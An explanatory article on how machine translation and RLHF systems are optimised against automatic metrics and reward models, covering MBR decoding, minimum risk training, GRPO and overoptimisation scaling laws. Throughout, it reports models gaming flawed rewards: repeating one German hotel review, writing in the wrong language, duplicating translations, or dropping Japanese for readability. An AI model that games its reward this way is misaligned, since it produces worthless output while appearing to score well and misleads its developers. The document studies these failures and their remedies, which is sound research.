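In both years, the automatic ranking also helped decide which systems people would rate, so a system with inflated scores could take another's place in the human evaluation. WMT (2026) ended this practice in the rules for its October conference. The organisers planned to have people evaluate every system except obviously broken ones, and not to publish a preliminary automatic ranking.

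Participants still choose outputs automatically. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a series of refined translations. Language-model judges then compared the candidates in pairs, and the program kept the winner of the vote. On WMT25 data, this worked clearly better than scoring each candidate separately and taking the highest-scoring one.

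Comparing candidates in pairs does not remove interference, because the judge's preferences still determine the winner. Pombal and colleagues ran MBR for Chinese–English with Prometheus 2, an open language-model judge. The average score it gave the outputs rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET fell from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF from 49.80 to 46.99.

### Real gains behind inflated scores

MBR can improve translations even when it inflates their scores. Pombal and colleagues cite four studies from 2022 and 2023 in which human raters preferred translations chosen with quality metrics, by MBR or similar methods, to those from ordinary decoding. In the normal model of best-of-n, selecting by an imperfect metric also brings a real gain, but the metric overstates it.

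The competition results fit this. Tower won more language pairs at WMT24 than any other participant's entry, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the organisers added for comparison, won nine. Shy-hunyuan-MT was the best system at WMT25 among those with open weights and at most 20 billion parameters. Neither result shows how much selection by a metric contributed, since a strong model could have done well without it. A developer can measure that contribution by having people compare the same model's translations with and without MBR.

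### Removing noise from the comparisons

Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026) measured interference in a weaker translation model, the 418-million-parameter M2M100, and proposed a remedy in *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. They sampled 256 English–German candidates per sentence. Selecting among them using MBR with COMET raised the COMET score from 75.1 to 83.1, a far larger gain than Tower's, but lowered BLEU by 0.5 points.

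Four of the five other metrics also rose, including chrF by 0.5 points, although the researchers describe such gains as coming at the expense of other metrics. MBR with BLEURT fit that description better, raising BLEURT by 7.4 points and lowering BLEU by 1.4, while chrF barely changed.

Comparing each candidate with more references improved both the metric used for selection and the others. When MBR selected by COMET, using 256 references instead of four raised COMET by a further 0.8 points and BLEU by 0.8. The extra references made each candidate's average score less noisy, while the number of candidates stayed at 256.

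Their remedy works on the table of comparisons, with one row per candidate and one column per reference. After standardising the scores, they apply singular value decomposition, which splits the table into a sum of simple patterns, strongest first. In each pattern, the entry for candidate i and reference j is

σ × aᵢ × bⱼ

where σ is the pattern's strength, aᵢ is a number for the candidate and bⱼ a number for the reference. The program keeps only the strongest one, two or three patterns, adds them up to get a smoother table, and chooses the candidate with the highest average as before. The assumption is that the strong patterns reflect real agreement among the translations and the weak ones are noise. For COMET, the strongest pattern alone accounted for 76.5% of the variation, compared with 48.4% for BLEU.

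Keeping one pattern effectively replaces MBR's plain average with a weighted one, in which references that fit the main pattern count for more. This can reduce the influence of a few odd comparisons, but it is much less suited to removing a consistent bias. If a metric overrates a candidate against every reference, as in the example with C, the error affects the candidate's whole row of scores and looks like real agreement.

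The results fit this. With BLEURT and one pattern, the BLEURT score fell by 1.0 point, about a seventh of what MBR had added, and all the other metrics rose by 0.07 to 0.56 points. With COMET and two patterns, COMET rose by another 0.17 points, so the remedy did not reduce the inflation in COMET's score. With BLEU and one pattern, every metric fell slightly.

Soetedjo and colleagues measured these changes only with automatic metrics, so it is unclear whether readers would notice an improvement. In some of their examples, the translation clearly changed. For "My water heater is set pretty low", MBR with COMET chose a German sentence meaning that the water temperature is pretty low, while the new method chose one that kept the reference to the setting. For "Do I have to pay any duties or customs?", MBR with BLEU chose a sensible translation, but the new method chose one that asks about "Zölle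 oder Zölle" ("customs or customs"). Both translations had a BLEU score of 14.5.

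## Training a model's weights on a metric

A developer can use a metric to train a model so that the model tends to produce high-scoring translations, instead of using the metric to choose among the model's translations, as in MBR decoding. This avoids generating many candidates for every request, but it builds the metric's errors into the weights.

Translation models usually learn by raising the probability of each successive word in a human reference translation. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, identify two problems with this method. During training the model always continues the reference, but in use it continues its own output, which may already contain mistakes. The training objective also scores one word at a time, so it may be only weakly related to metrics such as BLEU that score whole translations.

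### How a score can change the weights

Training normally involves calculating, for each weight, whether a small increase would help or hurt. BLEU can't be used this way because a small change in a weight usually leaves the score the same. MERT searches over one weight at a time, which was practical for the 15 or so weights of a statistical system but isn't for the millions in a neural model.

The solution is to treat each translation's score as a fixed number and adjust the model's probability of writing that translation. A small change in a weight slightly changes these probabilities, so training can make high-scoring translations more likely without any information about how the metric works.

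Minimum risk training does this by minimising the expected loss, or risk:

risk = sum over translations y of P(y) × Δ(y)

P(y) is the model's probability of writing y for a given source sentence, and Δ(y) is a loss such as the negative of y's BLEU score. In an example from Shen and colleagues, three possible translations have losses of −1.0, −0.5 and −0.3. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 has a risk, or expected loss, of −0.50. Shifting probability toward the best translation, so that the probabilities become 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, lowers the risk to −0.83.

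A real model can write far too many translations to add up. Shen and colleagues therefore sample up to 100 for each source sentence, add the human reference, and rescale the probabilities within this set:

Q(y) = P(y)^α / (sum of P(y′)^α over the set)

The setting α controls how heavily Q weights the most likely translations. Training raises a translation's probability if its score is above the set's Q-weighted average and lowers it otherwise.

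The policy gradient, a standard method in reinforcement learning, maximises the expected reward over everything the model could write. It relies on this identity:

gradient of expected reward = average of r(y) × gradient of log P(y)

Here r(y) is the reward for output y, and the average is over outputs sampled from the model. The program samples an output, scores it, and changes the weights to make that output more likely in proportion to its score. If all scores are positive, every sampled output gets pushed up, and the model improves only because higher-scoring outputs get pushed up more. Subtracting a baseline, such as the average score, makes the updates much less noisy without changing their average direction.

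Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at the company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, takes the baseline from a group of outputs for the same input:

1. The model generates several outputs, often eight.
2. The metric gives each output k a score r_k.
3. The program converts the scores into advantages: A_k = (r_k − mean) / standard deviation, both computed within the group.
4. It changes the weights to increase the average of min(ρ_k × A_k, clip(ρ_k) × A_k) − β × KL.

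In step 4, ρ_k is the output's new probability divided by its probability when the model generated it. The clip function limits this ratio to a range such as 0.8 to 1.2, so making an output much more likely before drawing new samples doesn't improve the objective. KL divergence measures how far the model's output distribution has moved from its starting point, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving.

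### One update with four outputs

Suppose a translation model has only four possible outputs for a sentence, each with a probability of 25%. Output A is a good translation, B is clumsy, and C has the wrong day. D is a stock sentence unrelated to the source, and the metric wrongly gives it the highest score.

The mean score is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.112. In the simplest model, with one adjustable number per output, a step of size 1 multiplies each probability by e^(A_k/4) and rescales the results to total 100%. The last column repeats the calculation for a metric that correctly scores D at 0.

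| Output | Score | Advantage | Probability after the update | Probability if D had scored 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, good | 0.80 | 0.45 | 27% | 30% |
| B, clumsy | 0.70 | −0.45 | 22% | 28% |
| C, wrong day | 0.60 | −1.34 | 17% | 26% |
| D, unrelated | 0.90 | 1.34 | 34% | 16% |

(Clipping would slow this down by removing the incentive to raise D above 30% until the model had generated new outputs.)

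The mistake about D also affects the other outputs. D's inflated score raises the group's average, so the update makes the clumsy but usable translation less likely, whereas a correct metric would have made it more likely.

The update also raises D's chance of appearing in the next group of four from 68% to 81%, so D will probably receive another undeserved reward.

A rare flaw spreads slowly at first, since training can reward an output only if the model generates it. But if the metric overrates a stock sentence for every source, training can reward that sentence throughout the data, while it rewards a good translation only for its own source. One would therefore expect flaws that the metric overrates regardless of the source to spread furthest.

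### Summaries and pictures

An early case involved a metric that ignored readability. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a model to summarise news articles using ROUGE as the reward. Their baseline was the score of the summary that the model wrote by always choosing the likeliest next word. They compared this with ordinary training on human summaries and with a mixture of the two:

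| Training objective | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of human summaries | 38.30 | 14.81 |
| ROUGE | 41.16 | 15.75 |
| Both | 39.87 | 15.82 |

Of the three models, the one trained only on ROUGE had the highest ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, but human raters found its summaries the least readable. They liked the summaries from the model trained on both ROUGE and likelihood best. Copying the first three sentences of each article scored 39.2 on ROUGE-1, higher than the model trained only on likelihood, so ROUGE-1 was already a doubtful measure of summary quality.

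*Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018) kept the mixed objective to preserve readability. *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018) left the scores of the model trained only on ROUGE out of its comparison because that model's summaries read so badly. It used reinforcement learning to select sentences for rewriting, and human judges rated the resulting summaries of 100 articles above those of an earlier system for both relevance and readability.

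Image generators can have the same problem. *Flow-GRPO* (2025) describes training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with GenEval as the reward. GenEval uses an object detector to check whether an image contains the requested objects in the right number, colours and positions. GenEval accuracy rose from 63% to 95%. Without a KL penalty, however, image quality deteriorated. GenEval does not penalise this as long as the detector can still recognise the objects.

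### One hotel review for every source sentence

*BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023) compares how training on different metrics affects a translation model. Yan, Wang and colleagues first trained models in the usual way to translate in both directions between English and each of German, Chinese and Finnish. They then continued with minimum risk training on a single metric per run, using 12 candidates per sentence, and kept the checkpoint that scored highest on that metric.

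Besides BLEU, BLEURT and COMET, they used three metrics that need a short introduction. BERTScore compares the words of the translation and the reference by their representations in a language model. BARTScore uses the probability that a language model gives to a text. UniTE is a learned metric trained on human judgements, like COMET. These are the changes in each score for English–German, relative to the model before this second stage:

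| Trained on | BLEU | BERTScore | BLEURT | COMET | UniTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| BERTScore | +1% | +1% | +1% | +5% | +4% |
| BARTScore | −100% | −177% | −80% | −574% | −397% |
| BLEURT | −100% | −107% | +15% | −435% | −423% |
| COMET | −15% | −3% | +2% | +13% | +11% |
| UniTE | −32% | −12% | 0% | +3% | +19% |

(Falls of more than 100% mean that a positive score became negative. The UniTE figures are for the version that compares the translation only with the reference.)

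Training on BLEURT raised the model's BLEURT score by 15% but made the model unusable. For 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, it produced the same rambling German hotel review, which begins "Lage vom Hotel war grundsätzlich bestens" ("Location of the hotel was basically excellent") and includes the non-word "hilfehilfsbereit". For another 386, it produced the same review with one letter capitalized differently. These two texts made up over a third of its output.

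The review scored well against almost any reference. BLEURT gave it 0.87 when the reference was "123", 0.90 when it was "a", and 0.83 when it was "May the sunshine always be with you." Yan and colleagues call such a text a universal translation. Early stopping based on BLEURT would not have helped, because the broken model was the checkpoint with the highest BLEURT score.

The German–English model trained on BARTScore often just repeated "Mallorca!" many times. When the researchers used a variant of BARTScore that measures how well the output predicts the reference, they instead found universal suffixes, which the model could add to a correct translation without lowering its score.

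Yan and colleagues propose two causes. The first is repetition in the training data. The German–English data contain many similar hotel reviews, with sentences such as "The room was clean and comfortable", so the translation model could already produce such text easily. BLEURT learned partly from related data and from many artificial examples, which may have taught it to overrate the same patterns. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the researchers did not retrain BLEURT without the reviews.

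The second cause is how a metric computes its score. BARTScore equates quality with probability, and language models often assign very high probability to simple repetition. Such a metric could reward repetition even if its training data were perfectly balanced.

COMET and UniTE were much more robust. Training on either raised both scores, and the other metrics' scores changed smoothly. The underlying model may matter, since COMET and UniTE both start from the multilingual language model XLM-RoBERTa and BLEURT starts from a different one. BLEURT's artificial training examples could also be responsible, and the experiment doesn't separate these two explanations. Access to the source sentence doesn't explain the difference, because the UniTE version in the table doesn't use the source, while the BARTScore version used for English–German does.

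The agreement between COMET and UniTE is also weak evidence that the translations improved, because metrics built on the same language model may share flaws. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a flaw that all the metrics share. They collected no human ratings, so it's unclear whether the 15% fall in BLEU after training on COMET reflects worse translations or just different wording. The BLEURT model also reached its highest score after 5,750 training steps, compared with 550 for the COMET model, so it had more time to learn an exploit.

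The researchers repaired BLEURT training in two ways. One was to mix in the ordinary likelihood objective:

loss = λ × (minimum risk loss) + (1 − λ) × (likelihood loss)

With λ at 0.4 or 0.6, the collapse disappeared, BLEU and BERTScore stayed roughly stable, and the learned metrics rose. The likelihood term rewards the words of the reference, so it heavily penalizes a model that gives every source the same hotel review.

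The other fix was to train on a combination of metrics. BLEURT with BERTScore worked, and so did BLEURT with COMET, which raised COMET and UniTE scores by about 14.5%. In the example with four outputs, suppose a second metric gave A, B and C the same scores as the first but gave D 0.1. D's score would fall from 0.90 to an average of 0.50. D would then have the lowest score in the group instead of the highest, and training would make it less likely. This works only if the metrics make different errors.

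Yan and colleagues checked the fix by measuring the entropy of the outputs, which is low when a few sentences make up most of them. After training on BLEURT alone, the entropy was 6.58 bits, the same as if the outputs for 3,003 sources had consisted of about 96 equally common sentences. After training on either combination of metrics, it returned to 11.55 bits, the same as for the human references.

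### Wrong languages and repeated text

Newer metrics agree better with human judgments but still have flaws that training can exploit. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) aimed to improve translation for languages with few human translations. They trained only on untranslated text, so the reward had to come from quality estimation. They used a 2024 version of MetricX, which scores translations from −25 to 0.

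They found that this metric gave high scores to several kinds of failure. For an English sentence to be translated into Chinese, it gave −2.36 to a Korean translation, −3.08 to an English paraphrase and −2.05 to a Chinese translation with an invented addition. For another sentence, to be translated into Spanish, it scored a Portuguese translation (−1.85) above an overlong Spanish one (−3.11). Zouhar and colleagues had found a similar weakness in COMET, which barely penalised Ukrainian text in place of Russian.

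Training amplified these errors. LLaMAX3-8B, a language model built for translation, initially wrote in the wrong language 7.67% of the time. After training on the MetricX score alone, it did so 92.43% of the time. Some models repeated the source sentence, which the metric can score as a perfect translation.

Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model, learned to write every translation twice. MetricX can score a translation with or without a reference, and its input is all the texts joined together. Liu and colleagues think MetricX treated the second copy as a human reference that matched the translation exactly. The larger models did not do this.

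Their method, WALAR, adds two checks to the reward:

reward = −25, if the output is in the wrong language

reward = MetricX score + 20 × alignment score, otherwise

A language-identification program makes the first check. A second program masks passages in other languages, so that a model can't raise its alignment score by copying source words. The alignment score measures how well the words of the source and the translation match up. A multilingual language model represents each word as a list of numbers, and two words count as a pair if their representations are similar enough in both directions. The score is

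F = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

where P is the number of pairs divided by the length of the translation, and R is the same number divided by the length of the source.

Suppose a source has 20 words and a 20-word translation matches 18 of them. P and R are both 0.9, so F is 0.9 and contributes 18 points to the reward. If the model adds 20 words of invented detail, P falls to 0.45 and F to 0.6, which contributes 12 points. This six-point loss is much larger than the differences in MetricX scores between the faulty translations above.

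The researchers tested the effect of each check on LLaMAX3-8B in 1,414 language directions. Translations in the wrong language received the lowest possible xCOMET score. Their BLEU variant splits text into word pieces the same way for all languages.

| Reward | BLEU variant | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 17.3 | 65.0 |
| MetricX | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| MetricX and language check | 13.0 | 71.9 |
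| WALAR | 19.5 | 71.3 |

The version without the alignment score did slightly better on xCOMET, so a developer who relied on that metric would have dropped the alignment score. But that version's translations were too long, averaging 79 tokens, compared with 62 for the references and 65 for WALAR's translations. It also scored worse than the original model on the BLEU variant.

WALAR also improved the MetricX score from −7.42 to −5.40, but this gain is subject to metric interference because MetricX supplied part of the reward. MetricX used references in the evaluation but not in training, which removes only some of the bias. Liu and colleagues also tried a milder method, fine-tuning the model on the best of 32 translations according to the WALAR reward. This achieved about 70% of WALAR's gain on the BLEU variant but only 36% of its gain on MetricX and xCOMET. Reinforcement learning therefore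 added much more on the metrics closest to the reward, which suggests that some of the MetricX gain is inflated.

Two evaluations give better evidence that the translations really improved. The average grade given by Gemini 3 Flash, which played no part in training, rose from 57 to 67 out of 100. In blind comparisons for Azerbaijani–Portuguese, native speakers preferred the WALAR-trained model's translations in 42% of cases and the original model's in 24%. For English–Kannada, the figures were 51% and 10%. The speakers judged only two of the 1,414 translation directions, but their preferences agreed with the automatic scores in both.

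### Adding up two metrics

Combining metrics can fail if one of them dominates the total. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai et al., 2025) shows that GRPO tends to favour whichever reward varies more. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their sum has a standard deviation of 5.1. The advantage then has a correlation of 0.20 (1/5.1) with the first reward and 0.98 (5/5.1) with the second. Training will therefore mostly optimise the second, even if the developer meant them to count equally.

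One study trained small language models to translate English into easily readable Japanese or Chinese, using BLEURT to measure accuracy and a separate metric for readability. With ordinary GRPO, the Llama model learned to get excellent readability scores by avoiding Japanese altogether. In one example, it rewrote the source in simple English, which scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 on BLEURT, for a total of 1.56. A Japanese translation scored 0.40 and 0.69, for a total of 1.09.

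Their method, MO-GRPO, standardises each reward within the group before adding them up:

A_k = sum over rewards i of (r_ik − mean_i) / standard deviation_i

If the rewards are unrelated, each now has the same correlation with the advantage, which is 0.71 with two rewards. The table below shows the results for translation into Chinese with Llama. The last column shows how often GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained model's translation to the original model's.

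| Method | Not in Chinese | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 14.7% | 50% |
| GRPO | 68.7% | 33.2% |
| MO-GRPO | 5.6% | 71.7% |
| GRPO with language penalty | 1.2% | 71.5% |
| MO-GRPO with language penalty | 0.6% | 74.0% |

Penalising output that was not in Chinese helped GRPO about as much as the new normalisation did. A developer can add the penalty only after noticing the exploit, whereas normalisation can keep one metric from dominating the others before anyone has found its flaw. But normalisation cannot help when a flaw in the output raises both metrics. It also gives every metric equal weight, which is a poor choice if some are much less reliable than others. Ichihara and colleagues did not collect human ratings, so the preferences in the table depend on GPT-4o-mini being a good judge of translation into Chinese.

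### When training on a metric helps

*Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (Shu, Yoo and Ha, 2021) also trained translation models on BLEURT, two years before Yan and colleagues' study, but its models did not collapse. These models translated into English, the direction in which Yan and colleagues found BLEURT training much safer. Shu, Yoo and Ha also used an earlier version of BLEURT and a different training objective. For each source sentence, they took ten candidate translations and widened the gap between the model's scores for the candidates BLEURT rated best and worst.

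For Japanese–English, BLEURT rose from 0.154 to 0.202 while BLEU fell from 28.8 to 20.8. Human raters did not see a comparable decline in quality. Amazon Mechanical Turk workers compared the two models' outputs on 50 examples per language pair, with a reference translation available. Three workers judged each example, and the majority view was used. For accuracy of meaning, they preferred the BLEURT-trained model in 26% of the Japanese–English examples and the original model in 29%, and the rest were ties.

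Across the three language pairs tested, the BLEURT-trained models did better than the originals on coverage (how much of the content they kept), by 23% to 17%. Shu and colleagues call this a clear sign of improvement, but the gap is only about nine sentences out of 150 and could easily be chance. Models trained on a version of BLEU had a larger lead over the originals on accuracy of meaning, 26% to 16%. The study is good evidence that training on BLEURT doesn't necessarily ruin a model, but much weaker evidence that it improves one.

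The strongest human preference comes from Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026), in *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*. They used GRPO to train NLLB-200, an open translation model from Meta, to translate from English into 13 languages. The reward was the average of CometKiwi and LaBSE, which measures how similar two sentences in different languages are in meaning. Scores on chrF++, which played no part in the reward, rose for all 13 languages. (Better results do not always mean that the metric was informative, since some language models improve on mathematics problems even with random rewards.)

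Annotators then compared 50 pairs of translations for each of four languages without knowing which model produced each translation. For Traditional Chinese, where chrF++ had risen by 3.94 points, they preferred the trained model in 68% of cases and the original in 8%. For Turkish, Bengali and Polish, where it had risen by less than two points, they had no significant preference. With 50 pairs per language, the test could easily have missed a modest improvement.

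The Chinese result may also be unusual. The original NLLB-200 often confuses Traditional and Simplified Chinese characters, so training had an obvious fault to correct. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues suggest more generally that gains are largest where a model starts out weak and the reward can clearly tell good translations from bad. But when they leave out Traditional Chinese, languages with higher starting scores tend to gain more (rank correlation 0.67), which contradicts the idea that gains are largest where the model starts out weak.

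The same method also broke a Tibetan system. Its best checkpoint in a run of about 3,000 steps gained 3 points on chrF++, but in a run of 10,000 steps with different training text, the score eventually fell from over 20 to below 2. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues attribute this to the way GRPO standardises scores. As training goes on, the outputs in a group come to have almost the same score, and dividing by a tiny standard deviation magnifies trivial differences. Scores of 0.7505, 0.7495, 0.7485 and 0.7515 give the same advantages as the 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.90 in the worked example, although differences that small are probably noise in the metric.

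## How true quality rises and then falls under optimisation

Developers would like to predict when further optimisation will start to do harm, as it did to the Tibetan system. The number of training steps is a poor measure of optimisation, because some steps change a model much more than others and best-of-n has no training steps. Researchers mostly use KL divergence instead.

### KL divergence as a measure of optimisation

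For a single request, the KL divergence between an optimised model and its starting point is

KL = sum over outputs y of P(y) × log(P(y) / P₀(y))

where P₀(y) is the starting model's probability of writing y and P(y) is the optimised model's. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. KL is zero if the two models behave identically, and it grows as the new model concentrates on outputs that the old one rarely wrote. In the earlier example with four equally likely outputs, the single training update came to 0.03 nats. A model that always wrote the same one of the four would be log 4 = 1.39 nats from the start.

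KL limits how much optimisation can improve quality. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove that if quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, no model within K nats of the original can exceed its average quality by more than σ × √(2K). Quadrupling the KL therefore only doubles the maximum possible gain, which is one reason researchers often plot quality against d = √KL.

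For best-of-n, KL has a simple formula. Let u be the share of the model's outputs that score below a given output. The winner of n draws has rank u with density n × u^(n−1), compared with 1 for a single draw. Averaging the logarithm of that ratio over all winners gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula gives 1.40 nats for 10 candidates, 3.62 for 100 and 5.91 for 1,000. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) treats it as an upper bound, since the true value is lower when candidates repeat. For a model with only two equally likely outputs, the true value never exceeds log 2 = 0.69 nats, however many candidates the model generates.

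KL is a poor scale for comparing different methods. Suppose a model writes "do not" and "don't" equally often, and training makes it always write "don't". In a text with 50 such places, KL rises by 50 × log 2, about 35 nats, while quality hardly changes. An important change can also need very little KL. Raising the share of answers with an invented citation from 1% to 10% takes only 0.14 nats.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that when a metric's errors are heavy-tailed, some models can reach arbitrarily high average scores under a KL penalty and still be no better than the original. Suppose one in a trillion of the original model's outputs scores a million. A model that writes such outputs 0.1% of the time raises the average score by about 1,000, with a KL divergence from the original of only 0.02 nats. If scores were normally distributed, outputs that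 rare would be about seven standard deviations above average, and the same shift would raise the average by only 0.007 standard deviations. The reward models tested in the paper appeared to have light tails, so the result is mainly a warning about future reward models.

### Measuring the curve

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reported this rise and fall in quality before anyone had fitted a formula to it. The researchers used a reward model to train models to summarise Reddit posts, varied how far each could move from its starting point, and had labellers compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse, and eventually higher reward-model scores predicted worse summaries. With best-of-n selection by ROUGE, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with reward models.

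Mapping many such curves would take a huge number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton had a model play the part of the raters:

1. A language model with 1.2 billion parameters wrote pairs of answers to the same instructions. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters marked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs.
2. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. These were the proxies.
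3. They optimised the language model against one proxy at a time, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning.
4. They scored the results with the gold model, whose verdict counted as true quality. The starting model's average was set at 0, and the unit was the standard deviation of the gold scores.

The proxy's score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. With d = √KL, these formulas fitted the gold scores well:

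quality = d × (α − β × d) for best-of-n

quality = d × (α − β × log d) for reinforcement learning

The coefficient α mostly sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors pull it down later. The second formula cannot be right very close to zero because its slope there is infinite. Gao and colleagues tried several formulas before choosing these, so a good fit alone would be weak evidence. But they chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

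### Where the peak lies

Quality peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

d = α / (2β), with a quality of α² / (4β)

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at

d = exp(α/β − 1), with a quality of β × exp(α/β − 1)

With invented coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, true quality peaks at d = 2, or a KL of 4 nats, which corresponds to about 147 candidates.

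| Candidates (n) | KL (nats) | Quality gained |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.66 |

Ten candidates already give 83% of the best possible gain, and anything from about 30 to 1,000 gives at least 95%. A developer who is unsure where the peak lies therefore loses little by stopping early. Overshooting the peak also loses little at first, because KL grows slowly with n. The gain would not disappear until about 24 million candidates.

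Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, which are also invented values, quality peaks at a KL of 20 nats and falls back to zero at 148. The KL at the peak depends exponentially on α/β, so it is very sensitive to the proxy's errors. If β were 0.15, the peak would move from 20 nats to 106.

In the experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same quality. KL rose with the logarithm of n in best-of-n but roughly with the square of the number of steps in reinforcement learning, where each step starts from the model that the last one produced. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy's score. Reinforcement learning initially had the larger gap between the two scores but reached a higher peak gold score. Developers also watch KL during training because a very large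 value can mean that the code has a bug or the model is broken, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxies could be optimised further before true quality fell. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for every proxy size, while β fell smoothly as the proxies grew, so a larger proxy mainly made the peak in true quality later and higher.

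More training data for the proxy also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons gave much better results, but going through the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference.

The size of the model being optimised mattered less than Gao and colleagues had expected. The 6-billion-parameter model started out better than the 1.2-billion one and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and other evidence is mixed. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites one study in which more capable agents exploited faulty rewards more. In another, a 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimised less than a 1-billion one when both learned directly from preference pairs,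 without a separate reward model.

A KL penalty in the reward acted like early stopping. Training settled at a lower KL, but the gold score at any given KL was the same as without the penalty. The proxy score at a given KL was higher, so the penalty widened the gap between apparent and true quality. The researchers warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

The formula also predicts the benefit of collecting new labels and retraining the proxy during optimisation. If the coefficients stay constant and each of k rounds covers an equal share of d, the predicted additional gain is β × d × log k. Each extra round helps less than the one before, since log k is 0.69 for two rounds, 1.10 for three and 1.39 for four.

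Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this with a 410-million-parameter language model and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. After a single round, gold scores collapsed beyond about 200 nats and fell below the starting level. Later rounds avoided this collapse, although improvements slowed after three rounds and some overoptimisation remained after four. Training each new proxy on all the labels so far and restarting the language model from its original state worked best. Continuing from the last model, as the formula assumes, worked much worse because a model that had overoptimised rarely recovered.

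### A model as the gold standard

The main weakness of these experiments is that the gold standard is itself a model. In one example of this problem, Gao and colleagues asked, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", and used a 12-million-parameter proxy to choose among more and more answers.

| Candidates (n) | Chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
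| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The gold model correctly rated the sponge above the tornado, but it rated the pothole higher still, which few people would agree with. Both models also started from the GPT-3 series, so they may share errors that the experiment cannot detect. The researchers acknowledge this and add that human labels can differ from what people really want.

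*AlpacaFarm* (2023) compares human and model raters. It trained reward models on crowd workers' preferences, optimised a 7-billion-parameter language model against those models, and had crowd workers judge the results. With more optimisation, the share of answers that people preferred to those of an older OpenAI model rose and then fell, both with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n. The fall disappeared when GPT-4 with a single prompt replaced the crowd workers in both roles. GPT-4 also judged best-of-1,024 much better than reinforcement learning, whereas people preferred reinforcement learning (a 55.1% win rate, compared with 50.7% for best-of-1,024).

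The researchers suspect that the difference comes from GPT-4's consistency. Low agreement with people does not explain it, because GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as they agreed with each other. A single GPT-4 label differed from the majority of three others 10% of the time, compared with 35% for human labels. Noisy labels produce worse reward models. When the researchers used 13 different simulated raters and reversed a quarter of the training labels at random, the rise and fall reappeared. Gao and colleagues' gold model always chose the answer with the higher score, so its labels were perfectly consistent. With real human labels, the same number of comparisons might therefore produce a weaker proxy and an earlier peak.

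### Later measurements

Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment on a larger scale and asked how far a given amount of preference data allows a developer to optimise. A 70-billion-parameter reward model labelled up to 300,000 pairs of answers, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They summarise their result as

best achievable gain ∝ √(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget in nats.

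The log M arises because M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers. Even perfect labels give no information about other answers, so the best the developer can do is pick the best of those 2M. The highest of m normally distributed values grows roughly as √(2 log m), so each further gain takes much more data. By this formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the maximum by only 40%. A developer should let K grow with log M, since a smaller budget wastes information and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

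For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, compared with 80.3% for √M. But log M alone explained 99.0%, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the fact that peak quality grows slowly with M. Because every dataset had 300 comparisons per instruction, larger datasets also covered more instructions, from two in the smallest to 1,000 in the largest. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from the variety of instructions rather than the number of comparisons. The formula describes the height of the peak but does not predict how quality falls afterwards.

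Aouad and colleagues used two forms of optimisation, best-of-n and exponential tilting. Tilting multiplies each output's original probability by e^(t × score) and rescales the results to total 100%. It gives the highest possible average score for a given KL, so it represents an ideal form of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. They did not train a language model on the proxies or collect human ratings.

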